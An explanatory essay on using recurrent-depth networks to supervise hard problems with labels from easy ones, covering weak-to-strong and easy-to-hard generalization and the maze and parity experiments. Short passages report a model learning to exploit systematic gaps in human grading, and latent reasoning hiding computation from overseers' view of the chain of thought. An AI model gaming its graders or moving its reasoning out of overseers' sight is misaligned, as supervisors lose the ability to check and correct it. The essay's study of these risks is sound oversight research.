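# Recurrent Depth as a Way to Supervise Hard Reasoning with Easy Labeled Problems

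## What is the supervision problem, and what is recurrent depth?

A neural network with recurrent depth runs one block of layers repeatedly on its own internal state before giving an output. Each run of the block is called an iteration. Users can change the number of iterations after training, so a network trained on small problems with ten iterations can run for a hundred on a large one. This interests AI safety researchers because it might require only the labels they already have. People can reliably mark answers to easy problems, but marking answers to hard ones is less reliable, and sometimes impossible. The proposal is to train the network on easy problems with few iterations, then run it for more iterations on hard ones. This rests on several premises, each of which needs its own defense.

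### Where labels come from and where they fail

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs score well by a standard that somebody has to supply. For an arithmetic problem or a multiple-choice question, the standard is a label, which is the correct answer stored with the question. For essays, advice or code, developers rely on judgments instead. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs, and training makes highly rated behavior more likely.

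In the OpenAI study *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) call this procedure very effective as long as raters can tell good behavior from bad. They give the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code, where raters could not. A rater would have to decide whether the code does what the user wanted, whether the assistant's answers about it are honest, and whether it is safe to run, and nobody can do that reliably by reading it.

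A milder form of this problem already exists, because correct labels in a specialized field require specialists, who are scarce. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks (2024)* gives the example of two demanding question sets, MMLU and GPQA, that come with no training data.

Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, a 2025 list of open problems from the AI developer's alignment team, distinguishes three problems with labels at the edge of human knowledge: noise, systematic error and cost. Noise arises when experts agree that a question has a right answer but disagree about what it is. Systematic error arises when labelers repeatedly make the same kind of mistake. Cost is a problem because expert time and laboratory experiments are expensive.

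Random errors in labels do less damage than systematic ones, because they have no pattern for a model to learn. Burns and colleagues checked this in a small experiment. They trained linear classifiers on the internal features that a language model computes for a set of science questions. The supervising classifier used only some of the features. The student used those and more, so it could reproduce every mistake the supervisor made. When trained on the supervisor's labels, the student was hardly more accurate than the supervisor. The researchers then took the correct labels and flipped some at random until they were exactly as inaccurate as the supervisor's. Students trained on these labels scored well above the labels' own accuracy.

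Systematic errors in human judgment become a bigger problem as models get better. Anthropic explains this by distinguishing the true reward $R^*$, which marks answers that are correct, from the available reward $R$, which marks answers that fallible people judge to be correct. A model that understands human error well can predict the difference $R - R^*$, and training on $R$ then rewards it for exploiting that difference. Anthropic compares the model to a student who is more intelligent than the teacher and may learn to write answers that earn high grades while knowing that they are flawed.

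The general problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot reliably judge is called scalable oversight, though usage varies somewhat. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation (2024)* follows an older definition that treats it as a problem of cost, while Burns and colleagues reserve the term for techniques that improve human supervision and classify their own work separately. Anthropic uses it for the whole problem, which is more convenient because the proposals all address the same difficulty.

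### Better judges, flawed labels or easy labels

One response is to make people better at judging hard answers, usually with AI help. In debate, two models argue against each other in front of a human judge. In iterated amplification, a person breaks a question into smaller questions that assistants can answer. In recursive reward modelling, people evaluate with help from models they have already trained on easier evaluations. These methods rely on some structure in the problem, such as being able to split it into parts or check an answer more easily than find one. If they work, a better reward signal trains better assistants, which then help produce an even better signal. *Automated alignment is harder than you think (2026)* says it is unclear whether they work on the loosely defined research tasks where supervision is hardest.

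Another response accepts flawed labels on hard tasks and hopes that the model will do better than its labels. This is weak-to-strong generalization. To study it without waiting for superhuman systems, Burns and colleagues let a small language model stand in for the human supervisor. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on the results. They then measured how much of the gap between the two models the large one had closed:

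$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

Here "weak" is the supervisor's accuracy, "weak-to-strong" is the large model's accuracy when trained on the supervisor's labels, and "strong ceiling" is its accuracy when trained on correct labels. A value of 0 means the large model did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it did as well as it would have with correct labels.

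When a GPT-2-level model supervised a GPT-4 student, the method typically closed about half the gap on language tasks. Adding a training term that rewarded the student for its own confident predictions brought this close to 80%. Some gain is expected because a large model has already learned a good deal about the task from its general training, so the labels only need to draw that knowledge out. Results were much poorer on reward modeling, where a model predicts which of two replies people will prefer. Training from human feedback depends on this task.

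The researchers also give a reason their set-up may make the method look better than it is. Their strong models were rather bad at copying the weak model's mistakes. Future models will probably be very good at predicting human mistakes, so they could learn to repeat them, like a student with a less intelligent teacher.

Easy-to-hard generalization means doing well on hard problems after training only on easy, reliably labeled ones. A supervisor who relies on it leaves out doubtful labels. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, study it using competition math problems with five levels of difficulty. Training may use the problems, solutions and answers from levels 1 to 3, which count as easy. For levels 4 and 5, which count as hard, it may use the questions but no human-provided information about the answers. The researchers keep the hard answers for the final test,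 though a real supervisor would not have them.

Anthropic suggests that easy-only training may be especially useful when labels on hard tasks would be systematically wrong, since training on those labels would reward a model for imitating the errors. A language model's general training text still contains many human mistakes, but easy-only training doesn't reward the model for repeating them. The argument requires good easy labels, which Sun and colleagues assume outright. It is much weaker when the errors in the hard labels are random, because a model may average them out, and discarding the labels loses the correct information in them.

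A supervisor who labels only easy problems has no direct influence on how the model answers hard ones. Statisticians call this covariate shift, where the problems in use differ from those in training but the rule that connects problems to right answers stays the same. Two models can agree on every easy problem and disagree on the hard ones, so no amount of easy data will distinguish them. Something else has to favor the model that also gets the hard problems right, and recurrent depth is one candidate.

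### The same block, many times

Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, write a network with recurrent depth as

$$f(x; m) = h(r^m(p(x)))$$

where $x$ is the problem and $m$ is the number of iterations. The encoder $p$ turns the problem into an internal state, which is a large array of numbers. The block $r$ takes a state and returns a new state of the same shape, and this is why its output can go straight back in as its input. The notation $r^m$ means $m$ applications in a row, so that $r^2(z) = r(r(z))$. After the last application the output head $h$ converts the state into an answer.

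In a maze problem, for example, the input is a picture of the maze, and the label is a map of the same size with ones along the best path and zeros everywhere else. The encoder $p$ produces a first state from the picture, $r$ revises the state $m$ times, and $h$ converts the final state into a path. The label specifies only the finished path, not what any single iteration should accomplish. All the layers in these networks are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filter at every position, so a network trained on small mazes accepts larger ones without modification.

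In these networks $p$ has one layer, $r$ has four and $h$ has three. With 30 iterations, the number Bansal and colleagues used in training, a signal passes through 1 + 4 × 30 + 3 = 124 layers. With 300 iterations it passes through 1,204. The number of parameters stays the same because every iteration reuses the weights of $r$. A network's training depth is the largest number of iterations used in training. The proposal depends on how the network behaves when it runs for more iterations than that.

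An ordinary network has a fixed depth. Each layer has its own weights, and a network with $L$ middle layers computes $h(r_L(\cdots r_2(r_1(p(x)))))$. Making the network deeper after training would require adding a layer $r_{L+1}$ with untrained weights. This is a limitation because some problems need more consecutive steps as they grow, and a network with a fixed number of layers can only perform a limited number of steps.

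A recurrent network can always run another iteration with its trained weights, but the formula does not guarantee that the iteration will be useful. Training at a fixed $m$ optimizes only the answer after exactly $m$ iterations, and the state may drift anywhere afterwards. Bansal and colleagues found that earlier recurrent networks of this kind often lost their answers when run too long, which they called overthinking. One of their remedies was recall, which feeds the original problem back into the block at every iteration.

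### Looped language models

The same design works for language models, which produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish et al., 2025) presents one with 3.5 billion parameters. It is a transformer, the standard architecture for language models. Its first two layers encode the text, the middle four form the repeated block, and the last two turn the final state into probabilities for the next token. The repeated block starts from a random state and receives the encoded text at each iteration. The model has eight distinct layers, but at 32 iterations the computation is 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers deep.

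Unlike the maze networks, the model built by Geiping and colleagues was trained with a random number of iterations, averaging 32 but occasionally far higher. This was meant to let the model work with different numbers of iterations later. A model of this kind is called a looped language model.

Most current language models instead get extra computation for hard questions by writing out intermediate steps as text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each token comes from one pass through the layers and then becomes part of the input for the next pass, so a model that writes more also computes more. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) explains that in an ordinary transformer, results from the later layers can get back to the earlier ones only through the written tokens. A long enough chain of dependent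 steps therefore has to pass through text that people can read. Opaque serial depth measures how long a computation can get without passing through such text.

In latent reasoning, a model keeps its intermediate computation in its activations, the numbers its layers pass along, and writes none of it down. Geiping and colleagues see several advantages in this: the model needs no specially written examples of step-by-step reasoning, it can work with less text in memory, and it may handle kinds of reasoning that are hard to put into words. However, a supervisor would also find it harder to check reasoning that isn't in words.

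Recurrent depth is one form of latent reasoning. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer (2026)* distinguishes "horizontal" methods, which lengthen the sequence, from "vertical" ones, which repeat a block at the same position in the sequence. Coconut, a well-known horizontal method, feeds the model's last hidden state back as the next input in place of a written token.

A looped language model runs its loop separately at each position in the text. When the iterations end, the output layers use the final state to choose a token, and the next position starts from a fresh state, so the loop passes no extra hidden state from one token to the next. Later positions can still read the attention records that any transformer keeps of earlier ones, but each stage of the computation normally reads only the records from the same stage. The work of a late iteration therefore reaches an early one only through the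 chosen token. However, Geiping and colleagues also describe a variant in which different iterations share these records, and Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* that the unreadable computation in this variant can grow longer with every token.

A looped model can also write a chain of thought. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about model architectures, notes that reusing layers adds hidden computation before each token, just as ordinary layers do, and does not by itself suppress the visible text. But a model that computes more before each token may need fewer written steps, which would leave less of its reasoning visible to a reader. This became a public dispute in September 2026, when The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in its model Astra. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub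 Pachocki, and several colleagues accused The Information of causing undue alarm and said that the company had limited how far the model uses the looped design.

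## Why might extra iterations carry supervision from easy problems to hard ones?

A person who can solve a small maze can usually solve a much larger one by the same method, given more time. In 2021 Schwarzschild and colleagues tried to get neural networks to do the same, and they mentioned the case that matters for supervision, where training on the harder problems is impossible. Bansal and colleagues, who built on this work, end their paper by noting that people can't always know in advance how difficult the problems in their field will get. If their models cannot extrapolate, they miss the chance to solve "problems harder than those for which we already have answers". Bansal and colleagues did have answers to their own hard problems, since they needed them to measure accuracy. They studied extrapolation and did not use unreliable labels.

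Other researchers approach the question through supervision rather than architecture. Sun and colleagues cite Schwarzschild and colleagues for the easy-to-hard setting, but their own method trains a separate model to score solutions and doesn't use recurrent depth. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* cites both recurrence papers as evidence that extra computation helps on problems with more steps, but its experiments use ordinary language models. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) examines how models can keep learning once direct human supervision runs short. It organizes the problem by the sources of rewards and tasks, not by architecture.

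Tran Bao, Phung and colleagues (2026), in *DART*, come closest to combining the two lines of work. They take up easy-to-hard generalization from Sun and colleagues and remark that recurrent networks suit it, because such networks can adjust their depth to the input. They then move on to a new training method. No single source seems to set out the whole argument, so its premises have to come from both literatures:

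1. People can label the easy problems reliably.
2. Training on those labels produces a reusable procedure, and not a mapping that fits only the easy cases.
3. The hard problems need more steps of that same procedure.
4. The procedure stays accurate when it runs for longer than it did in training.
5. Someone can tell when premises 2, 3 and 4 hold.

If premises 1 to 4 are true, the answers to the hard problems will be right, but without premise 5 a supervisor has no grounds for using them.

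### Easy to label and easy to solve

The safest of the five premises is that easy labels are reliable. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* notes that physics PhD holders and students can get up to 40% of sufficiently specialized questions wrong, even when the questions have objective answers, which is a much higher error rate than anyone would expect in school arithmetic.

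However, this argument uses "easy" in two senses. A supervisor picks training problems that people label correctly, but the network extrapolates from problems that need few steps to problems that need many. A problem can be easy in one sense and hard in the other. Adding up ten thousand numbers takes many steps, but anyone with a spreadsheet can label it. Deciding whether a sentence in a contract is ambiguous may take very few steps, and two good lawyers may still disagree about it. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* compares six human measures of difficulty, including school grade, question length and number of reasoning steps, and finds that they differ considerably in practice.

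Errors that labelers share are also more worrying in a recurrent network than in an ordinary one. If the easy labels all contain the same mistake, the network may learn a procedure that includes it. It will then repeat the mistake at every iteration, and longer problems take more iterations.

### Two rules that fit the same labels

It is harder to tell whether the labels produce a reusable procedure, and a small example shows why. The running parity of a string of 0s and 1s has a 1 at each position where the number of 1s so far is odd, and a 0 where it is even. For example, the running parity of 1011 is 1101. Bansal and colleagues call this task prefix sums and train on 32-bit strings.

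One way to compute it is to pass a carry along the string from left to right. Every place in the answer starts out blank. At each iteration, every place looks at the answer immediately to its left. If that answer is still blank, the place stays blank. Otherwise it combines the answer on its left with its own input bit, and becomes 1 if exactly one of the two is 1. In symbols,

$$s_i \leftarrow s_{i-1} \oplus x_i$$

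where $x_i$ is the input bit at place $i$, $s_i$ is the answer there, and $\oplus$ means "exactly one of the two is 1". The leftmost place has no neighbor, so it uses $s_0 = 0$. For the input 1011 the computation runs as follows.

| Iteration | Place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 | Place 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | blank | blank | blank | blank |
| 1 | 1 | blank | blank | blank |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | blank | blank |
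| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | blank |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The carry moves one place per iteration, so 32 bits need 32 iterations and 512 bits need 512. The fifth iteration changes nothing, because the finished answer is a fixed point, meaning a state that another iteration leaves as it is. The rule also needs the input bits at every iteration, and recall supplies them. (The networks that Bansal and colleagues trained can move information faster than this. Their block has four layers, each of which reaches one place to either side, so 30 iterations are plenty for 32 bits.)

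Now take a rule that works like the carry rule but also counts iterations in its state and changes nothing once the count reaches 32. On a 32-bit string, this stop-at-32 rule gives the same answers as the carry rule. On a 512-bit string, it fills in the first 32 places correctly and leaves the other 480 blank, however many iterations the user allows.

More labels of the same kind would not help, because the two rules agree on all $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) strings of 32 bits.

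Weight sharing might still favor the carry rule. In a recurrent network, iteration 33 applies the same function as iteration 5, so any difference in their behavior must come from the input state.

But the state can hold a counter, and this turns out to be a large loophole. Suppose an ordinary network has $L$ layers $r_1, \ldots, r_L$. A single shared block can imitate all of them if its state consists of the usual numbers $z$ together with a count $c$ that starts at 0:

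$$r(z, c) = (r_{c+1}(z),\ c+1)$$

On its first application this block does what $r_1$ would do, on its second what $r_2$ would do, and so on up to $r_L$. So weight sharing alone doesn't exclude any mapping that an ordinary network could learn, as long as the block is big enough, but it does make some mappings more complex to implement. The imitation block has to contain all $L$ layers and some machinery for choosing among them, while the carry rule needs one short instruction. The case for recurrence therefore depends on training favoring simple solutions. Even then, the stop-at-32 rule needs only a counter more than the carry rule, so it is among the rivals that a bias toward simplicity excludes least firmly.

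Some evidence suggests that the form of a model affects which rule it learns. In an experiment in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023), an ordinary network had to learn the parity of fifteen inputs, which is their product when each input is 1 or −1. The researchers capped the number of −1s in each training example. As they lowered the cap, the network learned less of the full product and more of the products of just a few inputs. A sum of these smaller products can match the full parity on every training example and fail on others, so mappings that fit only the easy cases can arise in practice.

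*On Powerful Ways to Generate* (2025) describes a contrasting case in which a model with about 200 parameters learned to compute parity for strings of any length after training only on strings of length two. This model can delete tokens, so it can repeatedly look at the first two bits, remove any 0s, and remove the pair if both are 1s. A standard language model with far more parameters and data failed on strings longer than those in its training data. The small model doesn't use recurrent depth, and its designers gave it exactly the operation that a short solution requires. For harder tasks, nobody may know which operation is needed.

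The training procedure can also discourage counting. Bansal and colleagues run the network for a random number of iterations, treat the resulting state as a new starting point, and train the network to reach the solution after a random number of further iterations. This is meant to keep the network from learning behavior specific to a particular iteration, and it improved accuracy on long strings. However, it doesn't rule out the stop-at-32 rule, because both rules still receive the same score. The two random numbers never add up to more than the training depth, so if that depth is 32, training never goes past the point where the two rules start to differ. The restart also preserves the counter, because the counter is part of the state.

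Fan, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, match the number of iterations to each training problem. For parity, this is the number of bits, so a string of three bits gets three iterations and a string of four gets four. The same block must then produce a finished answer after different numbers of iterations, and the researchers expect this to teach it steps that work at any length, without any labels for the steps themselves. This is a stronger constraint than a fixed number of iterations, but a rule that fails beyond the longest training length still satisfies it. The method also requires knowing how many iterations each problem needs. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, object that in realistic settings nobody knows the complexity of a problem in advance.

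*Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) formalizes the question of how hard the easy problems must be for a method to learn the right rule. For a given learning method and true rule, it defines the minimum length of training data at which the method also gets longer inputs right. The work builds on Gold's 1967 theory, in which a learner sees more and more data and only has to be right eventually. A supervisor needs a stronger guarantee, because people can label problems only up to a certain length. Unfortunately, the minimum depends on the true rule. If that rule might be either the carry rule or the stop-at-32 rule, no method can be sure of getting it right from labels on 32-bit problems.

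### More of the same, or something else

Even if training has produced the carry rule, extra iterations will help on a hard problem only if repeating the step the network has already learned can solve it. Fan and colleagues require this of the tasks they study. Each task must have a program that prepares the input, applies one fixed step $T(n)$ times to a problem of length $n$, and then reads off the answer. For parity and for copying a string, $T(n) = n$, and for adding two $n$-digit numbers, $T(n) = n + 1$. They show that such programs exist for these tasks, but a supervisor with unsolved problems would have to assume that one exists for those problems.

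Tran Bao and colleagues define one problem as harder than another if its shortest solution is longer. By this definition, a Sudoku grid with half its cells blank is harder than one with 30% blank, although the grids are the same size. Extra iterations address this kind of difficulty most directly.

A larger input often requires more sequential steps, as in parity, but not always. If the task is to flip every bit in a string, each bit takes one step and doesn't depend on the others, so a 512-bit string needs no more sequential steps than a 32-bit one. A network that can flip 32 bits therefore gains nothing from running longer on 512. If it fails on the longer string, the cause must be something other than too few iterations, such as an inability to handle unfamiliar lengths.

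Repetition might help with knowledge as well as with arithmetic. Kohli and colleagues give the example of completing "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where a model must first retrieve John Lennon and then Yoko Ono. An ordinary transformer may have stored the fact about Lennon's marriage only in its early layers, which have already run by the time it identifies him. A looped transformer runs the same layers again, so each fact is available at every iteration.

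Extra iterations only combine facts that the model already has. Kohli and colleagues train on every individual fact in their artificial dataset and hold back only longer chains of them, for instance training on chains of up to five facts and testing on chains of ten. If the training data did not include whom Lennon married, extra iterations would not supply it. They also cite a finding by Saunshi and colleagues that looping helps reasoning but somewhat weakens memorization, so a looped model may have fewer facts to combine. Extra iterations also can't solve problems that require a laboratory experiment, because the missing fact isn't in anybody's training data.

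Other problems are hard because they need a new idea. One example is whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard after two diagonally opposite corners are removed. Someone who has solved small tiling puzzles by trial and error could try the same method here, but there would be an enormous number of arrangements to check. Thinking about the colors of the squares gives the answer quickly. Every domino covers one black square and one white one, but the missing corners have the same color, so 32 squares of one color and 30 of the other remain, and the dominoes can't cover them all.

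Extra iterations could in principle replace the idea here, because the search is finite, but they would be a poor replacement, and nothing would lead a network that has learned only to place dominoes to consider colors. Bansal and colleagues are more hopeful. They compare their networks to a person who learns to prove simple lemmas and can then prove more complex theorems by putting in more effort. This is plausible for theorems that follow from a longer chain of familiar moves. For other theorems, it depends on what the network learned from the lemmas, and the same labels could teach different things. A network that learned a general way of proposing and testing ideas might well produce new ones with more iterations, while one that learned a few proof patterns would produce longer proofs in those patterns.

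Finally, people may disagree about what counts as a good answer. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk on supervising hard tasks, Leike (2024) gives the example of deciding which of two assistant replies is less offensive, and says such questions might not have one crisp, correct answer. A model that runs longer could take more considerations into account, but the extra iterations won't teach it how to weigh them when they conflict. It can learn little about this from the easy labels, because they come from cases where the considerations mostly favor the same answer. If experts instead agree that there is a right answer and their dispute is about a long calculation, doing the calculation properly might settle it.

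Most of the problems that worry people combine a need for more steps with other difficulties. Reviewing a million lines of code, for example, requires following long chains of execution, which takes more steps. It may also require knowing how an outside library behaves, recognizing a kind of attack nobody has described before, and deciding whether the program does what its users would want. Extra iterations could help a model follow the execution very well without making its verdict on the whole program more reliable.

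### Running the procedure for longer

Even the right procedure can go wrong when it runs for longer. Suppose a procedure writes each step once, never revisits it, and gets each step wrong with probability 0.001. It completes 32 steps without error with probability $0.999^{32}$, or about 97%, and 512 steps with probability $0.999^{512}$, or about 60%. A supervisor who looked only at the easy 32-step problems would see few errors.

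The carry rule is sturdier than this because it recomputes every place from the input at every iteration. If a disturbance flips the answer at place 5 after the computation has finished, the next iteration corrects place 5 but uses the wrong value to compute place 6. The iteration after that corrects place 6 but makes place 7 wrong. The error keeps moving right, one place per iteration, until it passes the end of the string. This recovery requires recall, because a network that had lost the input bits could not recompute the answer. Recall does not protect against a flaw in the rule itself, because every iteration would then produce the wrong value again.

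Such flaws can be small. A real network stores its answers as decimal numbers, and the output head converts them to bits. Suppose the block multiplies a stored 1 by 0.98 at each iteration, and the head outputs 1 for anything above 0.5. After 30 iterations the number has fallen to about 0.55, and the answer is still right. After 35 it is about 0.49, and the answer becomes 0. This network has no counter and fits every label at a training depth of 30, but it loses correct answers soon afterwards, which is a simple form of overthinking.

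Procedures also differ in whether they need a stopping rule. With the carry rule, a user can choose any large enough number of iterations, because extra ones don't change the finished answer. A procedure that keeps changing its state needs a rule for when to stop. Fan and colleagues either give the model the correct number of iterations or stop where its output is most confident. The second method works without knowing the correct number, but it assumes that confidence still indicates correctness on problems harder than any the model has seen.

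### Knowing when the premises hold

Leike describes the general difficulty as making progress on a task without access to the correct labels. He thinks this is possible, partly because people can supervise other tasks, although he says it seems impossible at first. For parity, this suggests holding out some labeled problems that are slightly harder than those in training. A single 48-bit string would be enough to expose the stop-at-32 rule.

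A supervisor who can label strings of up to $N$ bits can test the network only up to $N$ bits, so a rule that fails just beyond that point will pass every test. A test at 48 bits, for example, would not expose a rule that stops working at 64. Passing is still some evidence that the rule extends further, since a network that trained on 32 bits and works on 48 has not stopped at its training length, and there is no obvious reason for it to stop at 64 in particular. But a gradual flaw, such as the shrinking number above, could cause failure at a length that is not special in any way, so a network with that flaw could pass at 48 bits and fail at 512.

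Some problems allow a more direct check. A supervisor who could not solve a huge maze can still trace the proposed path and see whether it reaches the exit without crossing a wall. Checking a running parity answer, however, takes as many steps as computing it, because each position must be checked against its neighbor.

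## How far have small recurrent networks gone beyond their training problems?

Experiments on recurrent depth and harder problems began with running parity and mazes. In 2021 a network trained on 9×9 mazes could solve most 13×13 mazes. By 2022 an improved design, again trained only on 9×9 mazes, could solve most 201×201 mazes. The same experiments included chess puzzles, where progress was much smaller.

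### The 2021 experiments

In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) trained recurrent networks on easy problems from three tasks and tested them on harder ones.

| Task | Training problems | Harder test problems |
|---|---|---|
| Running parity | 10,000 strings of 32 bits | Strings of 40 and 44 bits |
| Mazes | 50,000 mazes of 9×9 | 10,000 mazes of 13×13 |
| Chess puzzles | 600,000 puzzles rated below 1,385 | 100,000 puzzles rated above 1,385 |

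The chess puzzles come from Lichess, a free chess server that collects positions from real games where one move is clearly best. Each puzzle has a rating that rises when players fail to solve it and falls when they succeed. The network takes the board as input and has to mark the square the piece leaves and the square it moves to. A maze answer counts as correct only if it matches the whole path.

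For comparison, the researchers trained feed-forward networks that were the same except that they did not share weights. At equal depth, sharing weights helped a little, but both kinds of network still got most of the harder problems wrong. With 44 layers, the recurrent networks solved 31% of the 40-bit strings against 25% for the feed-forward networks, and 30% of the larger mazes against 23%.

Running the recurrent networks for more iterations made a much bigger difference, raising their accuracy on the harder strings above 90%. Networks trained to solve mazes using 20 iterations solved about half of the 13×13 mazes with 20 iterations and more than 70% with 25.

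Extra iterations let information travel further, but that probably isn't the only reason they help. A bit can travel only one place per layer. The last answer in a 44-bit string depends on the first bit, 43 places away, so a 40-layer network cannot compute it reliably. Feed-forward networks with 68 layers have enough reach, but they also failed on the longer strings. Feed-forward networks with 132, 264 and 528 layers fitted the 32-bit strings well, but their best results were 53% on 40 bits and 27% on 44 bits, and neither came from the deepest network.

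The recurrent networks' intermediate answers also suggest that they had learned something like the carry rule. On a 40-bit string, the early places settled first and the last ones settled only at the final iteration. Networks trained on 44-bit strings with ten iterations could solve every 16-bit test string in four iterations, as expected of a procedure that moves along the string and so finishes short strings sooner.

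Performance on chess also improved, but only modestly, and it was harder to see what the network was doing. In one example, its output favored no square after the first iteration. By the fifteenth, it gave weight to several moves with a rook and a check with the queen. Later iterations singled out the rook, and then the square to move it to.

The researchers also had to decide which iteration's answer to use, since a network could reach the right answer and then change it to a wrong one. One network found the correct path through a maze at its seventh iteration but had changed a few squares by the ninth. They therefore ran each network for a range of iterations and used the answer from the iteration where the network was most confident. For mazes, they averaged its confidence over all the squares.

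This confidence rule needs no labels, so a supervisor could use it on unsolved problems. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that confidence was a good guide to correctness on all three tasks. However, the rule only compares answers to the same problem, and the one with the highest confidence may still be wrong. The test problems were also only slightly harder than the training problems.

### Overthinking and two remedies

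Bansal and colleagues tested the 2021 design on much larger jumps in difficulty. Even after they made the networks wider and trained them with 30 iterations, none solved a single 512-bit string or 59×59 maze. On smaller jumps, such as from 32 to 48 bits, the networks did well at first, but their accuracy fell as the iterations continued, a problem known as overthinking.

One likely cause is that the 2021 networks receive the problem only once, through the encoder. After that, the internal state has to hold both the problem and the work done on it, and every iteration rewrites the state slightly imperfectly. After hundreds of iterations, the problem itself may be lost or distorted. Recall removes this danger by attaching a fresh copy of the problem to the state each time:

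$$z_{t+1} = r([z_t, x])$$

Here $z_t$ is the state after $t$ iterations, $x$ is the original problem, and the square brackets mean that the network stacks the two arrays. An extra layer then merges them into an array of the usual size, so the block has five layers instead of four.

The other remedy is the training with random restarts, which Bansal and colleagues implement as a progressive loss. (A loss is a number that measures how far a network's outputs are from the labels.) With a training depth of 30, they compute it as follows:

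1. Draw a random number $n$ from 0 to 29, for example 12, and run the network on a training problem for 12 iterations.
2. Keep the resulting state as a starting point, but ignore these 12 iterations when working out how to adjust the parameters.
3. Draw a random number $k$ from 1 to $30 - n$, which is 18 here. If $k$ is 7, run the network for seven more iterations.
4. Compare the answer with the label, and adjust the parameters according to their effect on the last seven iterations.

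This also trains the network to correct errors in a partial answer. The total loss combines the progressive loss with the ordinary loss after all 30 iterations:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{30} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{progressive}}$$

The best weight $\alpha$ was 1 for strings, 0.5 for chess and 0.01 for mazes. Always setting $n$ to 0, instead of using a random starting point, lowered accuracy on 512-bit strings from 97% to 90%.

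The next table gives each design's highest average accuracy at any number of iterations. The chess column uses the 100,000 puzzles ranked just above the training puzzles in difficulty.

| Design | 512-bit strings | 59×59 mazes | Harder chess puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 0% | 0% | 61.2% |
| Recurrent, as in 2021 | 0% | 0% | 78.8% |
| With progressive loss only | 11.3% | 0% | 82.3% |
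| With recall only | 96.2% | 82.7% | 82.1% |
| With both | 97.1% | 97.3% | 82.7% |

On strings, recall accounts for almost all of the improvement, and the progressive loss mainly makes the network faster. Accuracy peaked at 237 iterations with both and at 466 with recall alone. Labovich (2026), in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, found the same dependence on recall in a different architecture, small looped transformers. When trained on 32-bit strings without recall, they solved none of the 512-bit strings in any configuration he tried.

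On mazes, the progressive loss made more difference to accuracy. It also made training more dependable. Results varied by about 15 points either way with recall alone, but by less than one point with recall and the progressive loss together.

The 512-bit result is a clear case of extrapolation by iteration. Information can travel at most five places per iteration, so the last answer cannot depend on the first bit until the network has run for about 100 iterations. No network of this kind could have passed the test reliably with only the 30 iterations used in training.

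Bansal and colleagues then tested the best maze networks on 100 mazes of size 201×201, and the networks solved 74. Another 20 answers had one wrong pixel, and no answer had more than seven. The researchers also show a solved 801×801 maze. They report 20,000 iterations for it in one place and 10,000 in another, but only 20,000 fits their statement that the computation was 100,004 layers deep.

Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, independently confirmed that the network extrapolates to larger mazes. They tested it on 100 mazes at each of ten sizes up to 99×99, and the network solved all of them with 3,000 iterations. These sizes count walls as well as passages, so a 9×9 maze is a 5×5 grid of cells and a 99×99 maze is a 50×50 grid.

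### Could a supervisor have got the same results?

The table gives peak accuracies, and finding the number of iterations at which accuracy peaks requires the answers to the hard problems. A supervisor without those answers would have to choose the number another way. For the networks with both remedies, the supervisor could choose a very large number, because their accuracy stays roughly level after it peaks. The older networks needed the confidence rule, and even that reduced their overthinking only slightly.

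Before averaging, Bansal and colleagues also discarded any network that scored below 99% on the training problems. This removed about one in five of the maze networks with recall and about half of the chess networks. A supervisor could do the same, because this test uses only labels for easy problems.

A smaller experiment in the same work had a more worrying result. At a reviewer's suggestion, the researchers tried a loss that penalized slow solutions by giving later iterations more weight. The resulting maze networks scored above 99% in training and 93.8% on 33×33 mazes, but they solved none of the 59×59 mazes. Someone who could label mazes only up to 33×33 would have had little reason to expect complete failure at less than twice that size. The experiment was preliminary, but it shows that testing on slightly harder problems can miss failures on still harder ones.

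Tran Bao and colleagues note later findings that overthinking can also persist in compact networks despite the progressive loss. Their 2026 work still uses mazes and chess puzzles as tests.

### Interfering with a computation

High accuracy on large problems suggests that a network has learned a reusable procedure, but does not show how the procedure works. Bansal and colleagues investigated this by interfering with running networks.

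In one test on 13×13 mazes, the researchers added random noise to the state after the first iteration. Networks without recall solved none of the mazes. Networks with both remedies solved all of them, but took an average of 25 iterations instead of 22. In another test, they replaced the entire state with zeros at iteration 50, after the network had solved the maze. The networks with recall solved it again.

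The researchers also ran a network on maze B for 50 iterations, then gave its state to a network that was receiving maze A through recall. Networks with both remedies replaced B's path with A's in every case, while networks without recall never did.

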